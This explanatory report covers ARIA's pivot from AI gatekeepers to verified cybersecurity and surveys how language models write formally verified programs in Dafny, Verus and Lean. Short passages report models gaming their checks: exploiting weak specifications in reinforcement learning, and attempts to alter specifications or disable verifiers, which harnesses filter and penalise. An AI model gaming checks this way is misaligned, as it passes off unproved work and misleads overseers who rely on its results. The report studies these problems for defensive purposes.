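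ARIA also had a political goal. A country or company that uses powerful AI only behind gatekeepers gives up some of the benefits, and its rivals may not do the same. ARIA hoped to make this restraint a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing course alone. In its simplified model, the outcome depended on how long the restraint had to last and how much value the restricted systems produced in the meantime. ARIA aimed for less than 15 years and more than 5% of the potential value of unrestricted AI. By the end of that period, verified systems were supposed to be able to defend humanity against rogue AI.

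### The £18 million grant

ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation to run the whole machine-learning area. In its *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025), it offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they developed full proposals. It required the organisation to set new standards of governance and security, because it thought the capabilities could have serious side effects if handled carelessly. In June 2025, the *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered a grant of £18 million to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October.

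ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview that ARIA published in November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to fund would arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. The chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, and the chief executive agreed.

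This reasoning is convincing for writing models and finding proofs, since general-purpose models were getting better at both. It is less convincing for training networks that are easy to verify. Getting better at mathematics does not make a model easier to prove things about, and certified training has so far reduced accuracy considerably. Better models might do this research themselves, but that is a further prediction. Dalrymple himself referred only to "many" of the capabilities.

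ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding area, which it now calls tooling. The planned toolkit had focused on controlling physical systems, and Dalrymple wanted to extend it to software, hardware and other fields. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

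He gave two reasons for choosing such applications. If AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in other fields. The toolkit should also help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the open-source toolkit to train their next models. Proof checkers are harder to cheat than tests, and better models would in turn make the toolkit more valuable. Under the original plan, a specially governed organisation would have controlled the release of its models and code. The companies that train on ARIA's tools will instead decide what to do with the resulting models.

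### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next changed the applications area, where it had planned to spend an initial £5.4 million on preparing applications in physical systems and then fund a second phase. In 2026, it cancelled the second phase and turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish. ARIA explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. This plan assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had turned out to be false.

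Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as programme director. Her new thesis of May 2026 repeats that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. For these reasons, ARIA decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. It has since committed £22 million to eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware.

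ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant mainly for technical reasons, based on a forecast of what general-purpose models would soon be able to do. The decision would have made sense even if every government had endorsed gatekeepers, because ARIA could have used those models to build a gatekeeper for a power grid.

The programme chose software over gatekeepers for more political reasons. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI system behind it, so the same model is just as dangerous if a rival runs it without one. The original plan therefore depended on wide adoption. A verified firewall can protect its owner even from attackers who never agreed to use gatekeepers. Once agreement seemed unlikely and dangerous models were openly available, it made sense to work on defences that one country or company could adopt alone.

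The two reasons may also be connected, because faster technical progress could have undermined the political plan. The new thesis does not explain why agreement had become less likely, but a possible explanation follows from ARIA's 2024 model. In that model, restraint was supposed to be worthwhile if it was short and did not mean giving up too much. If unrestricted AI becomes very valuable within a few years, waiting up to 15 years for a safer alternative means giving up much more.

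ARIA still funds a common language for modelling physical and uncertain systems, including those that contain neural networks. Neither reason for turning to software is an admission that the critics were right about world models. But their objection is weakest for software, the field ARIA has moved to first. Programming languages, unlike human biology, have exact rules that people wrote down. As the tools mature, ARIA wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and it may open another call for applications in 2027.

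The change also leaves some of the original doubts unanswered. ARIA never ran the large machine-learning project that was supposed to show that AI systems with proofs can compete with those without. It also cancelled the phase that was to follow its preparatory work on physical applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027. If it succeeds, it will mainly have shown that AI can help people produce proofs about software and hardware, and it may provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper can safely run a power grid.

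The new plan also depends more openly on outside companies' AI systems. Proof checkers remove the need to trust these systems blindly, but ARIA acknowledges that the systems' usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of its open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Software was in the plan from the start

Verified software was already under discussion before ARIA's original plan ran into trouble. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues listed replacing existing code with verified code among their examples. They also said that partial successes such as provable cybersecurity would be valuable even if the most ambitious proposals failed. In her 2025 essay, more than a year before her new thesis, Ammann similarly argued that securing all critical computer systems would be a major achievement even if the approach never extended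 to physical ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues report that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro had gone further in 2023, proposing to replace neural networks, or important parts of them, with conventional programs that machines write and verify. The programs would run on hardware with its own proofs, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which his team turned a network's algorithm into Python code and proved it correct in Dafny.

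Tegmark used the demonstration to argue that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans the sale of drugs without them. A law requiring such bounds is easier to defend if they are technically possible. ARIA's new plan relies much less on such laws, because verified infrastructure is useful even without them.

Omohundro's comments on Ammann's essay from early 2025 are closer to ARIA's later position. He thought governments could regulate powerful AI more easily if it required enormous data centres. But recent results suggested to him that even models small enough to run on a phone might cause harm, so he concluded that society needs infrastructure that powerful AI cannot subvert. He still wanted gatekeepers, but in front of the things that need protection, such as DNA synthesizers, so that they would work against any AI system.

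Most existing infrastructure runs on old code that nobody formally specified, so there is nothing to prove it against. In the same essay, Ammann therefore called for tools that infer specifications from old programs and their tests, and for interfaces that help people work with them. She pointed to Atlas Computing, whose research agenda included these tasks. A language model rewriting such a program needs a specification before it can start the proof.

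## How does a language model write a program with its proof?

Once a specification exists, a language model can write the program and its proof together, and revise both until the proof checker accepts them. Bursuc and colleagues followed a simple version of this procedure in their vericoding experiments with Dafny, Verus and Lean. They used general-purpose models without further training.

### Generate, check, repair

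The model receives a file with the specification, the definitions the specification relies on, and marked gaps. One gap is for the program. Another is for helper functions and lemmas (smaller facts that the main proof can use once the checker has accepted them). The model returns only the text for the gaps, and a script pastes it into the original file, so the model cannot edit the specification.

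A filter then scans the new text for forbidden shortcuts such as Lean's placeholder. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a model to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would make the checker ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

Next, the proof checker runs on the completed file. If the text passes both the filter and the checker, the model has solved the task. Otherwise, the script sends the model the original file, the failed attempt and the error messages, with a request for a corrected version. Each model had five attempts, or ten on a harder set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. Every retry builds on the attempt before it, so a model may get stuck in a bad approach. Bursuc and colleagues did not test whether starting over would help.

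Newer systems extend this loop. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 20 attempts and has a language model keep a running summary of the lessons from them all. The model writing the program can return the whole file, so the system compares the specification with the original each time. A second language model looks for cheating that simple pattern searches miss, such as redefining a term in the specification so that the condition is always true. When a proof fails and Dafny can produce a concrete counterexample, the system also passes that to the model writing the program.

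### The largest element of an array

A method that finds the largest element of a non-empty array shows what the model has to write. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
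    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. The array must not be empty, the result m must be at least as large as every element, and m must itself be an element. Both conditions on the result are necessary. For the array [5, 3, 7], 100 meets only the first and 3 meets only the second. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of an example file that comes with Dafny, includes a proof that the two conditions together allow only one answer.

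The model writes everything between the outer braces. The program starts with the first element, which Dafny numbers 0, and goes through the rest one by one. The variable i counts the elements examined so far, and m holds the largest of them.

The three lines that begin with "invariant" do nothing when the program runs. They are there for the proof. A loop invariant holds before the loop and after every pass, as the tank's invariant held after every cycle. Here, it has three parts: i lies between 1 and the length of the array, m is at least as large as each of the first i elements, and m equals one of them. On [5, 3, 7], the variables change as follows:

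| | i | m | First i elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After one pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After two passes | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

The invariant has to meet the same three conditions as the tank's. Each is a proof obligation for Dafny:

- **It holds at the start.** Before the loop, the program has examined only the 5, and m is 5.
- **Each pass preserves it.** In the first pass, 3 is not greater than 5, so m stays at 5, which is still the largest of the first two elements. In the second pass, 7 is greater than 5, so m becomes 7, the largest of all three.
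- **At the end, it implies the specification.** The loop stops when i is no longer less than 3. The invariant limits i to at most 3, so i is exactly 3, and "the first i elements" are the whole array.

The table covers only one array, but the proof has to cover all of them. Suppose the invariant holds before some pass. If the next element is greater than m, it becomes the new m. The new m is then greater than every element checked before it, and it is itself an element. Otherwise, m stays the same and is at least as large as the next element too. In both cases, the invariant holds for one more element, and the argument works for an array of any length.

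According to the Dafny tutorial, the verifier also proves that a program has no runtime errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and that it eventually stops. Here, each pass leaves one fewer element to examine, so the loop must end.

### A missing invariant

Suppose the model's first attempt leaves out the second invariant, that m is at least as large as each of the first i elements. The program is still correct and would pass any test, but Dafny rejects it and reports that it cannot prove the first "ensures" line.

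Teaching slides from the University of Washington show how this happens. A verifier cannot check every possible number of passes through a loop, so it considers one arbitrary pass. It discards the values of all variables that the loop changes and assumes only the invariants. After the loop, Dafny can therefore use only the facts that i equals the length of the array and that m equals some element. The program never returns 3 for [5, 3, 7], but the remaining invariants allow it because 3 is an element of the array.

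The error message gives the condition that Dafny could not prove and its line number, but the model still has to work out which fact is missing. It might copy the failed condition into the loop as an invariant, so that m must always be at least as large as every element of the array. Dafny would reject this too, with a different message, because the new invariant is false at the start, when m is 5 and the array contains a 7.

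Restricting the condition to the first i elements restores the missing line. Course notes from the University of Maryland give the general method for a similar program that finds the smallest element, which is to take the condition that must hold at the end and replace the length of the array with the loop counter. A model trained on many such loops can apply this method without much trouble. Harder algorithms need invariants that follow less directly from the specification.

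### How Dafny proves the obligations

An SMT solver, rather than the model, found the argument that each pass preserves the invariant. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. Dafny translates the program and its annotations into a simpler language called Boogie, turns the obligations into logical formulas, and passes these to a solver called Z3 (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*).

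The solver looks for a case in which the obligation fails. Suppose the next element, a[i], is greater than m, so the new m equals a[i]. The invariant would fail if one of the first i + 1 elements were greater than the new m. The earlier elements are at most the old m, which is less than a[i], and a[i] itself equals the new m. No such case exists, so the obligation holds.

Conditions about every element of an array can cause a solver to fail because it has to choose which elements to consider. For example, lecture code from the University of Utah fills an array with the numbers from −n to n − 1, finds the maximum, and tries to prove that it is at least n − 1. This follows from the last element, but Dafny can't prove it until the programmer adds a line that mentions that element, even though the line adds no new information. When a proof fails, the model may therefore have to find out whether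 the program is wrong, an invariant is missing, or the solver only needs a hint.

### What Verus and Lean do differently

Verus also relies on an SMT solver, but it verifies Rust code. The compiler drops the specification and the proof, leaving an ordinary Rust program that engineers can combine with other Rust code. Dafny must first translate a program into a language such as C#, Java or Python, and this translation becomes part of the trusted base.

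The drawback is that the proof has to account for the details of real machines. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, so a Dafny program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n needs no proof that the sum will fit. A signed 32-bit integer in Rust cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and the sum passes that limit when n reaches 65,536. In Verus, the model therefore has to prove that the sum stays within the limit, which is possible only if the specification restricts n or the program uses a larger type. Verus also distinguishes the mathematical numbers in specifications from the machine numbers in programs, and Bursuc and colleagues found that models often confuse the two.

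In Lean, the model has to supply an explicit proof. It usually writes the proof with tactics, which are commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. To prove that a function returns the largest element of a list, a model might start with the tactic for induction. This leaves two goals, one for a list with a single element and one for a list formed by adding an element to one for which the result already holds. In the second goal, the model has to handle separately the case where the new element y is larger than the old maximum m. It also has to justify each inequality, for example with a lemma that x ≤ m and m < y imply x ≤ y. Some tactics find routine steps like this automatically, but all tactics have to produce a complete proof, which the kernel then checks.

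Lean proofs are more trustworthy because the kernel checks them. Dafny and Verus accept the solver's verdict, so their users have to trust a large solver and the translation of the program into formulas. Users of neural-network verifiers that report "proved" without supplying a proof are in a similar position. In Lean, a mistake in a tactic can waste the model's time, but it will not make the kernel accept a false proof.

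Lean also handles a wider range of mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) explains that more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. Lean's library contains hundreds of thousands of theorems, which is useful for programs such as cryptographic software, whose correctness depends on advanced algebra. Tan built a set of tasks from a cryptographic library written in Rust. Lean cannot check Rust directly, as Verus can, so the project the tasks come from uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the code into Lean. Aeneas did not reliably translate some features of Rust, and the project had to leave these out or rewrite them.

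Zhao and colleagues gave models equivalent specifications in all three languages and compared where the models got stuck. In Dafny, models could usually write valid code, so they spent their retries on the logic of the proof. In Verus, they often failed to write code that the tool could parse. In Lean, they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes used tactics or lemmas that do not exist.

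The simple loop may put Lean at a particular disadvantage. A person writing a Lean proof sees the remaining goals after every step, whereas Bursuc and colleagues gave their models this information only five times per task. Tan tried a more suitable procedure that breaks a proof into smaller goals, works on them separately and repairs the pieces that fail. With the same underlying model, this raised the success rate on a pilot set of Lean tasks from 46% to 69%.

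### Why general-purpose models can do this

Models have had little verified code to learn from. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and found about 400 million files in Python but only 120,000 in Dafny.

However, much of the work does not require knowing Dafny. The array program would look almost the same in any common language, and a programmer could state its invariant in plain English as "m is the largest element so far." A model that has learned to program and to reason mathematically mainly needs to put this into Dafny's notation, and Bursuc and colleagues included samples of the notation in their instructions. They found that models wrote implementations easily but had more trouble with invariants and proof steps. Adding an English description of the task to the formal specification did not significantly improve the results.

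The checker makes up for some of the missing experience. A model that gets the notation wrong receives an error message with the line number and can correct the mistake, as a programmer would in an unfamiliar language. In experiments by Erfan and colleagues, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B went from solving none of 11 problems to nine once it received the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and feedback from Dafny. The sample is small. The models also wrote their own specifications, which makes the checker easier to satisfy, so Erfan and colleagues ran the programs on test inputs as well.

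Breen and colleagues kept the specifications fixed. On 250 problems from programming competitions, GPT-5.5 succeeded 11.6% of the time with a single attempt, while their loop succeeded 56.4% of the time. Having 20 tries would presumably have produced some of this gain even without error messages.

Zhao and colleagues compared repeated repair with independent fresh attempts. Over 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny. GPT-OSS 120B stopped improving early, and repair worked no better for it than fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. So weaker models largely lack stronger models' ability to learn from a checker's messages, at least on hard algorithms.

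### The checker as a reward

The checker can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a numerical reward for each. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. People or other models have to judge the attempts at most writing tasks, but the checker can judge a program and its proof automatically, without anyone supplying a reference solution.

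Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on programming tasks in Dafny. The model made eight attempts at each task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if the program compiled but Dafny could not prove it correct. Anything else earned 0, including attempts that changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

The training method scores each of the eight attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose Dafny verifies two of the attempts and the other six only compile. The average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so the two successes each score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the successful programs more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and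 the model learns nothing, so the useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time.

The average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 0.02 to 0.58 over roughly 200,000 runs of Dafny. But Tan inspected some of the answers and found that many exploited weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0.

Tan then had a language model rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a second experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters could make up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages between attempts. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now carried a penalty of 0.5. On tasks outside the training set, the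 model's success rate within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

These experiments partly support Dalrymple's case for training models with proof checkers. In Tan's first experiment, Dafny correctly checked the models' programs against the specifications it was given. But reinforcement learning is good at finding loopholes in specifications, so large-scale training needs many good ones.

The checker can also ease the shortage of examples. Tan describes a system for Verus called SAFE, which adds the proofs that pass the checker to the model's training data. It also uses failed attempts to teach the model to debug.

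### Easy to prove, slow to run

Two programs that do the same job can differ in how easy they are to prove correct. For example, the largest element of an array is the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest. A recursive program follows this definition, calling itself on the rest of the array until only one element is left. Its proof needs no loop invariant, because one can assume that the call on the shorter array meets the specification and then show that the larger of its result and the first element meets the specification for the whole array.

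In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) measured this difference with Why3, a verification tool that also relies on SMT solvers. For each of 73 tasks, a language model wrote four programs, two with loops and two with recursion, all of which passed a set of tests. The model then added proof annotations and had two chances to repair them. In the end, Why3 verified 84 of the 146 recursive programs and 70 of the 146 programs with loops.

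Before any repairs, the gap was wider, at 58 to 38. This suggests that many of the loops were correct and only lacked the right invariants. Of the 138 programs that Why3 could not verify, 62 had only one goal left to prove. Writing several versions helped a little, since at least one version passed for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single type of program.

A model that is free to choose a program that is easy to prove may also choose a bad one. As Zhao and colleagues note, bubble sort and merge sort meet the same specification, though bubble sort takes far longer on a long list. They found that some models implemented simpler algorithms than requested, such as a standard data structure without the shortcut that makes it fast.

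Breen and colleagues tested how much this matters by translating their verified programs into Python and running them under the original competition's time and memory limits. Of the 75 programs for easy problems, 32 passed, 39 were too slow and four used too much memory. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation, because some Dafny data types are slow in Python. The rest came from the programs themselves, whose specifications required correct results but did not limit running time.

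## How much verified code can models write today?

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5).

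Pooling models is a legitimate way to produce verified code, because the proof checker can identify a successful attempt without human help. But it takes a lot of compute, since a single task could require 45 attempts at five per model.

The rates also cover fewer tasks than the size of the benchmark suggests. Bursuc and colleagues excluded about 1,600 specifications after compiling them and checking their quality. They reported another 4,000 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker, and GPT-5 solved 38% of those. The remaining 6,900 or so tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, but their difficulty varies a lot. At least one model solved 93% of the Dafny tasks from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. For arithmetic with very large numbers, that share was 48% in Dafny and 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts per model.

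Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successes and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from the original. So although the proofs were valid, about a quarter of them did not establish what the task's designers had intended.

### Filling in the hints

The task is easier if a correct program already exists. DafnyBench removes the loop invariants and assertions (lines that ask Dafny to prove an intermediate fact) from 782 verified programs. A model has to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. In the array example, the model would receive the specification and the loop, and would only have to restore the three invariants.

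Single-model success on DafnyBench rose by 21 percentage points in just over a year, from 68% for Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. Bursuc and colleagues reported a larger rise, from 68% to 96%, but the 96% combines the results of seven models, of which Claude Opus 4.1 was the best.

By June 2026, the repair loop of Breen and colleagues had raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on DafnyBench from 68.5% with a single attempt to 92.7%. They reported a 6.5-point lead over the best earlier result, but they were comparing it with a system that scored 86.2%, and their lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is 3.5 points. Scores on DafnyBench now have little room to improve, and models may have seen some of the answers in training because many of its programs come from GitHub.

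When the model also had to write the program, the loop solved only 56.4% of its competition problems. The model no longer started from code known to be correct, and the problems were harder. The rate was 75% on easy problems, 52% on medium ones and 28% on hard ones. Verified programs were often too slow, especially at medium difficulty, where only six of 52 ran within the competition's limits. Across the easy and medium levels, 38 of 200 problems ended in a program that was both proved correct and fast enough.

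### The same algorithms in three languages

The tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark differ between languages, so Dafny's lead could simply reflect easier tasks. Zhao and colleagues ruled this out with their equivalent specifications, which cover 77 textbook algorithms. Their scores count only programs that implement the requested algorithm:

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
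| Bursuc and colleagues, nine models combined | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny keeps its lead on identical algorithms. Part of that lead may still come from the specifications, which had to be the same in every language and so did not always follow Lean's usual style.

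The scores are lower than on the older benchmark because the proofs must cover a whole data structure at once. A red-black tree, for example, stores items in sorted order and colours each one red or black. To keep the tree balanced, every path from the top to the bottom must contain the same number of black items. Adding an item may require several local rearrangements, called rotations. It is relatively easy to prove that a rotation keeps the items in order, since it involves only a few of them, but proving that every path still has the same number of black items after the insertion requires an argument about the entire tree. Models did worst on advanced data structures and on algorithms for networks of connected points, where the proof often needs extra variables to record, for instance, which points the program has already visited.

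### Starting from plain language

In both of these benchmarks, the model receives a finished specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, also tested whether models can write one. They collected 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a description in English, a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results of ten models. With a single attempt at each task, it scored as follows:

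| The model receives | The model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Program | 97.5% |
| Specification | Program | 77.4% |
| Description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and program | Proof | 13.8% |
| Description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% |

If the three steps succeeded or failed independently, their rates would multiply to 7.7%, close to the 6.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved on the complete task. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite a slightly lower figure of 5.51%, which comes from an earlier version of the benchmark and covers only the LeetCode problems. Their own system, which divides the work among seven agents, succeeded in 7.79% of its attempts on these problems, but they warn that differences in procedure prevent a fair comparison.

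The complete task needs a separate test of the specification, because the proof checker will accept a program whose specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues audited another system whose programs Dafny nearly always accepted, and found that most had no specification of the result. Xie and colleagues therefore test that each specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. This test exposed 60 incomplete specifications in their own benchmark. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

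Proofs were the main obstacle in these results, but the 13.8% was for a single attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair, compared with 20.5% after ten independent attempts.

### Newer models and the proof bottleneck

In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported proofs for every problem in a 1,007-problem version of this benchmark (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). They work at Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier they tested. The verifier translates the Rust program and its specification into Lean, where the specification becomes one or more theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours.

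Each agent could submit a proof up to 40 times within three hours, but none needed more than seven submissions. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission. That figure is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because the agents could test drafts in Lean before submitting them and look up proofs that other agents had completed.

To see how much the model itself contributed, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original Verus task without these tools. They chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed ten attempts at each. The model solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Even on these problems, its first-attempt rate of 36% was far above GPT-5.5's average for the whole benchmark. However, the Verus proofs had been public since May, so the newer model may have learned some of them in training. No Lean proofs existed to copy, though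 a model could have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus proofs.

The ability is no longer limited to the most expensive models. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample at every reasoning-effort setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, did so at every setting except the lowest. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, failed all 43 attempts.

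The perfect score is on a filtered set of problems, so it does not mean that models can prove any program correct. Xie and colleagues discarded problems that needed features Verus does not support, such as floating-point arithmetic, and any that an AI agent and then a human expert could not verify in 20 minutes each. The Lean result also depends on the accuracy of the translation. Serbanuta and colleagues confirmed 658 of the translated specifications with the benchmark's tests. Of another 178, they reviewed only a sample of 40. They also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test inputs in total, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust originals.

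Above all, the agents received correct programs and specifications that experts had already reviewed. A system that could prove everything but wrote specifications no better than GPT-5.5 does would still fail on about 43% of the problems when starting from plain language. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results carry over to their customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

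### From single functions to repositories

Most of the tasks so far ask for one function or a few, but a repository (the complete code of a project) may contain thousands. Its functions call one another and share data structures, so a choice that simplifies the proof of one function can make another much harder to verify. The benchmark *Vero* (2026) tests this in Lean with 43 tasks based on real repositories. In one mode, the agent writes only the proofs, and in the other it also writes the code and has to keep all of it consistent.

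Results at an intermediate scale are encouraging. Tan describes VeriStruct, a system that works on data-structure modules in Verus, each combining several functions. It plans a module's invariants and specifications before attempting the proofs. It verified 128 of 129 functions and 10 of 11 complete modules.

Tan's own tests on an existing project went less well. Dalek-Bench, his set of Lean tasks from a cryptographic library, uses code that also runs in the messaging app Signal. Many of its proofs depend on facts from elsewhere in the project, which the agent must find and combine. Tan calls the preliminary results weak and says his system needs better ways to judge whether a partial proof is making progress. He finished this work in May 2026, before the release of the models that proved all of VeriContest, so his results may understate what is possible now.

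### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence that models can manage very large proofs comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude turned a version of that proof into one that Lean can check. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August 2026 and took about 11 days.

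The result has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of agents worked on it, using an internal model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens. A researcher occasionally told them which major result to work on next but otherwise gave little mathematical guidance.

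The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others. An agent can use this record to choose its next task, and can search descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving the same fact again. Prove2Me also stores statements separately from their proofs, which makes it faster to check a new piece.

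Lean accepted the finished proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms (statements that it accepts without proof). The axioms matter because a proof can add its own. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits presented a fake proof, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a bug that made compiled code disagree with Lean's logical definition of the same operation. The kernel was not at fault, and a list of the proof's axioms revealed an extra one, which assumes that the compiler is correct. Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses such an axiom.

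A large verified program also consists of many small results that depend on one another, because the proof for each function relies on the specifications of the functions it calls. The Fermat project suggests that the number of these results and the work of coordinating them need not stop an AI system from verifying large software. The earlier failures suggest that the system will need good records of the project as well as a good model.

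However, proving the theorem did not involve the hardest part of specifying software. Its statement fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Anthropic compared automatically with the one Claude had proved. Nobody has to check the thousands of definitions that Claude introduced for the proof, because the final statement does not use them. The specification of an operating system or a payment service may be thousands of lines long, and a mistake in any of them can change what the proof guarantees.

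Claude also had a detailed proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the main human effort to formalise the theorem, identifies it in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), as an exposition of Wiles's argument from 1995. New software comes without a published argument for its correctness, although the mathematics involved is usually much simpler. A theorem also does not have to run quickly or work with existing systems, and its statement never changes.

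### The price of a proof

The VeriContest run gives a rough idea of what machine-written proofs now cost. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, the most expensive cost $5.67, and the whole run cost $1,792. Xie and colleagues report that the programs average 37 lines, so the proofs cost about 5 cents per line of Rust.

Cheaper models can write most of the proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna try every theorem first and used Claude Opus 5.5 only when Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems. The recorded cost fell to $643, or less than 2 cents per line, though the costs of some sessions were not recorded. The median time per proof rose to 32 minutes, partly because of abandoned attempts and interruptions.

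At 5 cents per line, proofs for a program as long as seL4 would cost less than $500, while the original proof took a team years. But this rate comes from short, independent programs, and proving a single line of an operating system may require reasoning about the rest of the system. The rate also leaves out the cost of writing the programs, writing and reviewing the specifications, and building the verifier.

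Proofs are also much longer than the code they cover. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of Verus proof. According to Tan, published projects typically have three to ten lines of proof per line of code. A small edit to the code can invalidate a much longer proof.

A code change can break proofs in more of the codebase if it also changes the specification. If an engineer replaces the loop in the array program with a faster one, the new loop needs new invariants, but programs that call the method are unaffected because Dafny verifies them using only the method's specification. If the engineer changes what the method returns, Dafny has to recheck every program that calls it, and some of their proofs may fail. In Lean, even a change to the implementation can break proofs elsewhere, because a proof may refer directly to a function's definition.

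If a new proof costs about a dollar, having a model write one after each change may be cheaper than repairing the old one by hand. Models can also learn to repair proofs. Tan describes PoPilot, a model for the verification language F\*, whose training data included developers' fixes to broken proofs. But the programs in VeriContest never change, so its low costs are only for first proofs. If a change alters what the software is supposed to do, someone also has to revise the specification before a model can write the new proof.

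## What does a verified program leave unproved?

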